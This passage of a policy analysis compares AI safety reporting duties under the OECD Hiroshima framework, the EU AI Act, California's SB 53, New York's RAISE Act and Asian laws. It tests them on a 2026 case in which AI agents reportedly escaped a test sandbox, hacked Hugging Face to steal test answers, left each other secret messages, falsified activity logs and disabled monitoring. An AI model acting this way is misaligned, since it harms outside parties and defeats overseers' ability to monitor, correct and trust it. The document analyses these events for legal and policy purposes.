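The revenue test exempts the small laboratory from most of the duties, even though its model may be as dangerous as a large company's. A company that can raise enough money from investors to train a frontier model can probably pay a few people to write a safety framework, even if it has no customers yet, although the test is usually defended on the grounds that small firms cannot afford the paperwork. The cluster of 10,000 chips that would pass the EU threshold in about 29 days would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, which would cost about $139 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour. The laboratory in the example used twice as much compute.

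The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. The states use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose sales jump to $600 million in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, even if it released many powerful models before then.

The wording also matters for firms that fine-tune someone else's model. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a company that has itself used, or plans to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so a bank that slightly adapts a huge open-weight model is not one. Illinois dropped the words about the company's own use of compute from its definition, and its compute count includes the original training run. A rich bank there could therefore find it harder to show that it is not a large frontier developer. The legislators probably did not intend this.

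Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but outsiders cannot easily check the figure, whereas revenue appears in audited accounts. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to weigh these considerations in its yearly review of the definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, and to favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply early and that others can verify.

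Revenue is a reasonable basis for deciding who pays for annual audits, but a poor one for deciding who must assess whether a model could help to build a biological weapon, because that risk does not depend on the developer's sales. A direct test of capability would catch the cheap model, but nobody can run it until the model exists. The EU's combination comes closest to covering both companies, because compute gives an early warning and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, provided officials learn about it in time.

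## Public self-reporting through the OECD

Much of what EU and South Korean law requires developers to write about their riskiest models goes to officials, and the public may see little of it. The OECD, by contrast, publishes organisations' answers to its Reporting Framework questionnaire in full, but does not check whether they are true. By the end of November 2026 it had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 since it launched the second version of the questionnaire.

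### How an organisation files a report

An organisation can file a report if it is based in an OECD member state, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that now works jointly with the OECD) or in another country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that these conditions exclude organisations from as many as 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) through its Friends Group.

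*Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) divides reporting into six steps. The organisation picks a team, collects the documents it already has, plans meetings between departments, gets its managers' approval, submits the report online and updates it every year. Early on, it has to decide whether the report will describe one model, one service or the whole organisation. If it has not yet taken some measure, the handbook advises saying so and explaining why instead of leaving a blank.

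A company can prepare its report quickly. KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, gave the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds, and staff then checked them. This makes reporting feasible for a small firm, but it also means that a report can satisfy the OECD with only information that was already public.

Before submitting, the organisation confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD secretariat then checks three things:

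- the filer is based in an eligible country
- every question has an answer
- links and other supporting materials are accessible

The secretariat does not assess the substance of the answers. The developer in the earlier examples, whose model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, could answer the question on testing with one sentence about its commitment to safety and pass all three checks. The secretariat can ask for supporting information that it does not publish, or for an extra report before the next annual one.

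### What a listing means

If an organisation commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire, the OECD lists its name and logo on a web page under what it calls the HAIP Brand. This listing is the closest equivalent to signing the Code. The OECD states that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code. A report also does not count as compliance with any other rules.

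The only penalty the OECD can impose is to remove an organisation from its listing. It can do so if the organisation turns out to be ineligible, goes more than a year without renewing its report, ignores a request for more information, knowingly gives inaccurate information or acts "in a manner that is not in line with its submission". In principle, the last ground holds a company to what it reported. But the secretariat does not look for such cases, so somebody else would have to find the discrepancy and persuade the OECD to act.

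### The seven themes

Version 1 of the questionnaire has 39 questions under seven themes. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* matches each theme with actions in the Code.

| Theme | Questions | Actions in the Code | One thing it asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Tests of whether a model is fit to leave development |
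| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Access to unreleased model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Information on the sources of training data |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Staff training in risk management |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | Labels and watermarks |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | Research to reduce social and environmental risks |
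| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Support for digital literacy |

The questionnaire asks for more information about training data than the Code asks developers to include in their transparency reports, but it is weaker than the Code on dangerous capabilities. It asks how an organisation defines and classifies risks but does not list the seven groups of risk in action 1 of the Code, so a developer could answer all 39 questions without mentioning biological weapons, cyberattacks by its models or self-replication.

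Some questions also combine several subjects. One covers risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for people who report flaws. A company can fill in the box by answering only the first part.

### From the pilot to version 2.0

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to design ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Code. Experts from business, universities and civil society contributed to a draft reporting scheme. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that 20 organisations in 10 countries tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. The next tasks were to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, remove duplication and build an online form.

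The OECD launched version 1 on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Reports kept arriving throughout the year, so studies of the first round give different totals.

| Reports published | By | Who worked with this number |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | End of April 2025 | Researchers in Japan, who interviewed 11 of the filers |
| 20 | End of May 2025 | The OECD, for its analysis that September |
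| 24 | Late November 2025 | Bogen and colleagues |
| 25 | End of December 2025 | Nobody; this is the final total for the first round |

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's analysis of the reports, covers 20 organisations. The OECD's newer web pages describe it as covering all 25 reports, but the last five were published after it came out.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting form in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that the seven themes remain but several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a written answer. Readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one carries it out. The new form also has questions about AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little human help. Organisations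 can cite tools from an OECD catalogue of methods for making AI trustworthy.

According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by its launch, and 31 reports arrived between June and September. The organisations that pledged and those that reported only partly overlap. About 20 of the roughly 55 organisations on the OECD's list of pledges had filed by the end of November. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but has extended the deadline to 15 January 2027.

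Sixteen of the 31 organisations appear to have filed before. Nine of the 15 new filers were French, including the Paris transport operator RATP, although no French organisation had taken part in the first round. France's G7 presidency probably helped recruit them. Four more organisations filed in November, none of them a well-known developer.

### Which frontier developers took part

| Developer | First round, 2025 | Version 2.0, to the end of November 2026 |
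|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Filed | Filed |
| Google | Filed | Appears to have filed |
| Amazon | Filed | Pledged but had not filed |
| Cohere | Did not file | Filed |
| Mistral AI | Did not file | Pledged but had not filed |
| Meta and xAI | Did not file | Had not filed |

Meta and Mistral AI were among the 17 organisations that helped shape the framework. Bogen and colleagues noted that fewer than half of the 17 filed in the first round. No Chinese developer has filed in either round.

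A missing report does not show that a company's practices are poor. Meta, for instance, has published its own safety framework without submitting a report. However, it also declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI, which has not reported either, declined to sign most of it. Under both schemes, the public learns most about companies that were already willing to describe their work. Japan's government expects developers that follow the Hiroshima code of conduct to report, but nobody can require Meta or xAI to do so.

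### Ten pages or sixty

The first reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. According to an appendix by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's report was 60 pages long, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10. Anthropic's 10 pages include the questions, so its answers took up less space than that.

The first question is how the organisation defines and classifies risks. In response, Anthropic (2025) referred to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website. It answered most of the questionnaire this way, including a five-part question on security that covers model weights and insider threats. It answered the question on staff training directly, saying that all employees receive security and privacy training when they join and every year after that, and learn about the company's safety framework during their first days.

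Readers can compare the answer on training with another company's to see which does more. For the answer on risks, they have to find the right web page and the relevant passage, which may have changed since Anthropic filed. The information may be good, but a page that the company keeps updating is a poor record of what it did in April 2025.

The length of a report can also be a misleading measure of openness. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, wrote 43 pages, four times as many as Anthropic, but it has no frontier model. It marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

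These two are not unusual. Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports then available and found that a third relied heavily on links and about a third referred readers back to their own earlier answers. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a model. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, and the rest combined roles or took another approach. One company may therefore describe how it tested a model, while another answers the same question by describing how it buys software.

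Interviews with the people who drafted the reports help to explain this. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi spoke to representatives of 11 of the first 19 filers for about 30 to 45 minutes each. Many did not know how much detail to give, or whether to write about models or company policy. Some wrote for international bodies or governments, and others for business customers, the general public or their own staff. An engineer at a customer's company needs test procedures that would mean little to a student looking for a job, so a report that suits one may be useless to the other.

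The interviews are better evidence of why some companies filed than of why others did not, because all 11 companies interviewed had chosen to take part. Seven of the 11 were Japanese. The researchers could not interview the other eight filers, including Anthropic.

### What the answers reveal about safety

Perset and Fialho Esposito's analysis is the OECD's main account of what the first 20 organisations reported. The OECD says that organisations commonly used several layers of protection, such as filtering training data, testing in secure environments, releasing systems in stages and moderating their output. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and used more advanced methods to evaluate them. A few organisations were studying the security of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Companies often worked with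 governments and universities, but less with civil society.

The reports varied in how much they disclosed about training data. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier review of the first 19 reports, found that some developers of open-weight models documented their data thoroughly, while others, especially firms that sell to other businesses, disclosed much less.

All of this information comes from the companies themselves, so the OECD can establish that many of them report adversarial testing, but not whether the tests are any good. Bogen and colleagues considered most answers too general and too hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly distinguish what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out.

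The reports lack detail partly because many of the questions are about whether an organisation does something, not what exactly it does. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had policies but gave little detail on how they kept personal information out of a model's answers. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under heavy public scrutiny, which had the resources to write the most detailed reports, sometimes gave less detail and referred readers to documents of their own choosing.

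The report comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the report appeared. Brookings says donations did not influence the findings. If these ties had any effect, they probably made the report less critical of the framework, so they are little reason to doubt its criticisms.

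### The first figures from version 2.0

On 1 December the OECD published its first detailed results from the new form, on AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* is based on the 31 reports from June to September, and 26 of those organisations build or deploy agents. Of the 26:

- 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents
- 16 describe how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's life
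- 8 assess the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that the agent can reach

Assessing the whole system matters because an agent's danger depends on what it is connected to. A model that writes harmless code in a chat window can do damage if someone gives it the password to a hospital's network. Even a firm with fewer than ten employees reports that it examines which connectors and tools each AI product can reach and what the product could do without a human.

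These figures would have been hard to get from version 1, which had no questions about agents and let companies decide what to mention. They also show a gap that companies and their customers can act on. Eighteen of the 26 did not describe a whole-system assessment, though some of them may carry one out.

The numbers are less useful for judging frontier developers. The totals count OpenAI and a tiny consultancy equally, although a failure at OpenAI could do far more harm. The totals also don't measure how well a practice works. A company can have a practice for identifying the risks of agents and still lose control of its agents. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, while the OECD was collecting these reports.

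### What the new version fixed

Version 2.0 addresses several complaints about the first version. In a contribution to the handbook by Ema and colleagues, Microsoft had asked for separate modules for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy them. The new form distinguishes these three roles, so a company like TELUS Digital should have fewer irrelevant questions to answer. The boxes make answers easier to count, and the added structure should reduce uncertainty about what to write.

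The handbook also criticised the disappearance of an organisation's old report when it filed a new one. By November 2026 the OECD's list showed the 2025 and 2026 reports of Microsoft, OpenAI and others as separate entries. Readers can now compare reports from year to year, though links to web pages that have since changed will still complicate this. The questions also differ between the two versions, so the first comparison will be harder than later ones.

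The new version did not add verification. The OECD warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit before publishing it. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a modest improvement that would not require OECD inspections. Companies would state which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, who the auditor was and what they found, so that readers could give those parts more weight.

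There are reasonable arguments against going further. The OECD has no power to enter a company or demand its files, and few small firms would volunteer for an inspection. Ema and colleagues thought audits might work better outside the framework. For the largest developers, the Illinois audits and the EU AI Office's powers partly make up for the lack of OECD inspections. A large frontier developer that lied about a catastrophic risk in its OECD report might also break California's SB 53, but a smaller company that exaggerated its safety work would risk much less.

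### The argument over ranking

The filers largely agree that nobody should rank the reports. When Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected strongly. They feared that a company that admitted a weakness would rank below one that kept quiet, and that companies would stop taking part.

Fear of a ranking is reasonable while the answers are unverified, because companies could rank higher just by writing confidently. But the people who objected mostly worked for companies that would have been ranked. A company with excellent practices also gains little from reporting if readers cannot tell it apart from a mediocre one. Bogen and colleagues suspected that some companies might resist closer comparison because it would expose their gaps.

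Companies cannot prevent others from scoring their reports, because the reports are public. Researchers scored 16 companies on the White House commitments without asking permission, and version 2.0 makes such scoring easier because it has boxes to count. The OECD could reduce the harm by making clear which answers describe existing practices and which describe plans, so that a company that is honest about a gap does not look worse than one that is vague.

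### Who reads the reports

A public report can put pressure on a company only if customers, investors or officials read it. There is little evidence that they do. Bogen and colleagues received 110 responses to a survey they advertised through LinkedIn, mailing lists and online chat groups. About half the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. People who answer a survey on AI governance probably know more about the subject than most, so awareness among ordinary business customers is likely to be lower.

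There are some signs that people are using the reports. Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer of language models, wrote in the handbook that its sales teams now had clear material for explaining its safety work to clients. Interviewees in Tokyo had read other companies' reports and complained about how much they varied. Bogen and colleagues recommended that governments and large customers count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. That would give companies a stronger reason to file reports and customers a reason to read them.

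### Wider participation and frontier risk

The Reporting Framework is now aimed at a much wider group than the developers for whom the G7 wrote the Code. Bogen and colleagues quote the OECD's definition of an advanced AI system for reporting purposes, which covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. With version 2.0, the OECD sought to attract both small and medium-sized firms and companies that deploy other developers' models.

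Supporters of including more organizations can fairly reply that many failures happen after a model leaves its developer. A hospital that connects a chatbot to patient records needs to manage that risk itself, and its report may help other hospitals. Asking different questions of different roles also allows more organizations to report without making the questions for frontier developers easier.

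There is a danger that people will judge the process by how many organizations take part. The second round so far has no report from Amazon, and Meta and xAI are still missing, which a rise from 25 reports to 35 would not make up for. The public would learn more about frontier risk from one detailed account by xAI of how it tests whether its models can help people develop biological weapons than from a dozen reports by firms that use chatbots for customer service.

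Evidence from outside the framework suggests that companies avoid the most serious subjects when they can choose their own. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) studied 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. A language model sorted passages by which of 24 AI risks they acknowledged, and people checked the results. A company counted as acknowledging a risk even if it described no response to it.

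Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimated 62%, plus or minus about eight points. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers or users do not want). Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities, although the experts the researchers consulted ranked them among the most severe risks.

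The study did not examine the OECD reports, and it left out companies whose shares were not publicly traded at the end of 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies it covered may also do work that they don't disclose. Even so, the results make the OECD filers look better, since writing any report on AI risk puts a company ahead of most large firms. They also make the lack of a list of dangerous capabilities in version 1 of the questionnaire look more serious, because companies that define their own risks will probably report more about discrimination than about loss of control.

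### Whether reporting changes what companies do

The best-supported benefit of reporting is better coordination inside the companies. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and managers. The interviewees in Tokyo gave similar accounts, and some had needed to collect information that no department had put together before. This is plausible, because a company has to find out how it handles incidents before it can explain it. But the evidence comes from people describing a project they had worked on, and none of the evaluations compares the safety of companies that filed with that of similar companies that did not.

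Legislation may have influenced the reports more than reporting has influenced companies. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that first-round filers emphasised EU law as a basis for their approach to governance. Some of the good practice they reported may therefore exist because a law required it or soon would.

Saeri and colleagues see a hopeful precedent in climate reporting. Companies once published emissions in whatever form they liked. A common framework in 2017 made the figures easier to compare, and regulators later built mandatory standards on it. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. The OECD's questionnaire could be a similar first step for AI. However, the British reduction followed a legal duty, and emissions figures are much easier to compare than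 descriptions of red-teaming.

Saeri and colleagues recommend that each company report on a standard set of risks, plus others chosen to suit its industry and role, and state which safeguards address each one. Under such a rule, the developer of the flaw-finding model would have to list cyberattacks as a risk and explain what it does to prevent them. Version 1 covers risks and safeguards in separate questions, so a company can describe many of each without showing which safeguards address which risks.

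## One developer and one incident under each set of rules

Suppose an American company has annual revenue of $1 billion and has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. This is 30 times the EU's compute threshold and three times the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. The company has no office in Tokyo or Seoul, but it plans to launch a chatbot based on the model in the EU, California, New York, Japan and South Korea on 1 March 2027, when New York's RAISE Act will already be in force.

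| | Do the rules apply? | What the company must do before release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, but only guidance and a general duty to cooperate with the government | Nothing compulsory | None |
| EU | Yes, as the provider of a model with systemic risk | Notify the Commission and publish a summary of the training data. If it signed the Code of Practice, also send the AI Office its safety framework and a model report | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $30 million |
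| California | Yes, as a large frontier developer | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Yes, as a large frontier developer | Publish the same documents and file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea | Yes, though the safety duties apply only if the model meets further conditions | Appoint a domestic representative and tell users that the product uses generative AI | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

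None of the five sets of rules requires an official to approve the model before launch. The EU comes closest, because a company that signed the Code of Practice would have to finish its framework by 15 February, two weeks before the launch.

A company of this size brings in enough revenue to cover the EU's maximum fine in about 11 days, California's in under nine hours and South Korea's in under 11 minutes. The EU's maximum also rises with revenue, so if the company's revenue rose to $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million in the EU and still $1 million per violation in California.

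### Reportable incidents in the American states

After the launch, the company has to know which accidents it must report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
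3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a thief copied the company's weights and sold them to a rival, the company would have to report the theft under the first item only if somebody was hurt. The Act's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider version that also covers damage to property, but that version only helps determine which employees the chapter protects.

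The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved in-house use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act is unclear on whether this warning replaces the 15-day report, so a careful developer would do both.

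The public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. If a model attacked a company's systems, the company could therefore report it directly to the state. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, according to Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Both states give developers 72 hours to report one, instead of California's 15 days. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by keeping its internal investigation open. California's 15 days start on "discovering" the incident, and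 a developer could argue that it had not discovered one until it was sure.

### Reportable incidents in the EU

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". Article 3 defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
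- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's only deadline for these providers is "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives signatories more precise limits for a first report, which depend on the outcome:

| Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
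| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because officials can still stop an attack from spreading. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The company then has to update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final one within 60 days after that. The AI Office asks for the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and eventually the root cause, which is far more than California's form requires.

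The second line of the table also widens the definition. Article 3 does not mention cyberattacks, so a company that has not signed the code could argue that an attack counts only if it caused one of the four kinds of harm.

### Recipients, deadlines and publicity

| | Recipient | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary, first due on 1 January 2027 |
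| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary from January 2028 |
| EU | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code of Practice | No report that the company must publish |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT receives the results of safety work | None for a single incident | No report that the company must publish |
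| Japan | None specified | None | No report that the company must publish |
| G7 Code, action 4 | Other developers, governments, civil society and academics | None | Whatever the developer chooses |

In New York, incident reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, according to EconoTimes. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. New York's annual summary can also include recommended changes to the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

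South Korean law requires developers of the largest models to monitor safety incidents but does not define a reportable incident. Japan plans to introduce a duty to report serious incidents. Until that duty becomes law, ministers rely on the company or the press to learn of cases they could study under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act.

### Testing the definitions on the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, apparently to obtain the answers to their test.

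California's definition covers frontier models whether or not the public can use them, so it can still apply to the hack even though OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. The fact that the agents were in a test matters only for the fourth kind of incident, which excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so that exclusion does not apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

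A bigger obstacle is that no one was physically injured. Only the fourth kind of incident could still apply, because the first and third require an injury or a death, and the second requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which under the Act means mass casualties or damage above $1 billion.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena checked the incident against each condition of that definition. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may also have been using every available means to finish a task. The exclusion for tests arguably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the damage was limited and fell far short of mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the reporting duty arguably did not apply.

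California's officials were more definite. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, the AI evaluator METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. These findings make the argument for deception considerably stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote or Snow testified. They are weaker evidence that a catastrophe had become more likely, although the fact that hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without instructions is at least some evidence of that.

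The same analysis would apply in New York and Illinois, whose laws were not yet in force.

The EU's definition fits the hack better. It does not require physical injury, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, expressly covers cyberattacks. Even without the code, the hack could count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental-rights law if the agents accessed personal information. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

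Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models in testing. The Commission says it does and considers the earlier RubyGems escape reportable. On that view, OpenAI had five days to report the July hack once it knew its models were involved.

Neither South Korea nor Japan would have required a report. South Korean officials had found no model that met all the conditions for the safety duties, and Japan had only guidance.

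The G7 Code has the broadest coverage because action 4 also applies to unreleased models and to events in which no one is hurt. The July hack involved a security risk, a dangerous capability and an attempt to get around safeguards, all of which action 4 covers. But OpenAI could have waited a year to tell anyone about the hack without missing a deadline under the Code.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Most of what the public knows comes from the two companies and from investigators whom OpenAI invited in.

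- *16 July.* Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. It had detected and stopped the attack on its own.
- *20 July.* OpenAI disclosed a different incident, in which an unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and posted to the software site GitHub.
- *21 July.* OpenAI announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable unreleased model.
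- *26 August.* OpenAI published a report acknowledging that experimental models had also compromised parts of its research infrastructure. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.
- *Early October.* OpenAI reported that agents it used in-house had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

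The October disclosure comes closer to California's fourth category than the hack does, because that category covers subverting a developer's monitoring. But OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had used deception and their behavior had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company filed one.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the hack for OpenAI. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response had been. Their report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did but weak evidence about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

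A compulsory report to California would have told the public even less. OpenAI's voluntary post of 21 July was public and probably contained more detail than the state's form requires. If the law had applied, the state would have received a brief confidential statement, and the public would have waited until January for an anonymised summary. Officials would have benefited more, because they would have known what to ask for.

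### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group, in the San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, did not watch its experiments closely enough and misled the public about its safety work. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, although it had made only 27 of these cases public.

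The two claims that Xinhua describes are based on general laws, not on SB 53. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Neither requires Bonta to show that the hack was a critical safety incident, so a company can have no duty to report an accident but still have to defend itself in court over how it happened.

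Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, 400 times as much. The court orders he wants matter more, because they would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance and give up any profits from the violations. SB 53's only penalty is a fine, and no California official can order a change in testing under it.

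OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) gives the first point some support, describing recent escapes from test environments by agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta as well as OpenAI. But a central issue in the case is whether OpenAI described its own safety practices honestly, and other companies' accidents would not show that it had. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

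### The argument for reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena object that if a law bases reporting on deaths and billion-dollar losses, the government will mostly receive reports of events it would hear about anyway. Such a law also requires a developer to decide whether a model was deceptive, or had become more dangerous, before anyone has investigated. They would require developers to report the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, even if no harm resulted. More generally, they want companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards.

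State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

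The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Its concern about too many reports is reasonable. If the figure in Bonta's complaint is right, a rule covering every loss of control would have required more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone, and an office with few AI specialists could miss the serious ones. A company might also test its models less thoroughly if each surprising result meant more paperwork.

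Arnold and Llerena offer a partial solution to both problems. Companies could send a simple notice of most events and combine the details in periodic reports, while officials could demand more about the few that worried them. A law could also set minimum standards for testing, so that a company could not avoid reports by testing less carefully. These measures would give officials much more information about near misses at a modest cost, provided the state hired people who could understand it.

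Congress is considering a lower threshold as well. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the bill's four kinds of incident would require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the website LessWrong.

### When one filing can serve several authorities

Before a release, the company can use one well-written system card to meet California's and New York's requirements, as well as the G7's request for a public report. The card cannot replace the company's EU documents, because the AI Office wants an unredacted account of the risks and a summary of the training data in the office's own format.

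Incident reports are harder to share because the authorities set different deadlines. Suppose that in April 2027 agents running on the hypothetical company's model escape from a test and shut down the computers of a hospital in Munich, and a patient dies. Because the loss of control caused a death, the company must report the incident in California and New York, even though it happened in Germany. It also counts as a serious incident in the EU.

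Under both California and New York law, the company has 24 hours to warn a suitable authority if other patients are still in danger. It has two days to report to the AI Office if the disruption to the hospital is serious and irreversible, or five days if the attack is only a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's report is due within 72 hours and California's within 15 days. The company would do best to write one full account in the first two days, send it to the AI Office and adapt it for the American forms. It would still have to file separately with each authority and explain to California why the incident met the state's definition.

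If nobody had been hurt, much of this common work would not be required. The EU would still expect a report on the cyberattack, but California and New York might not.

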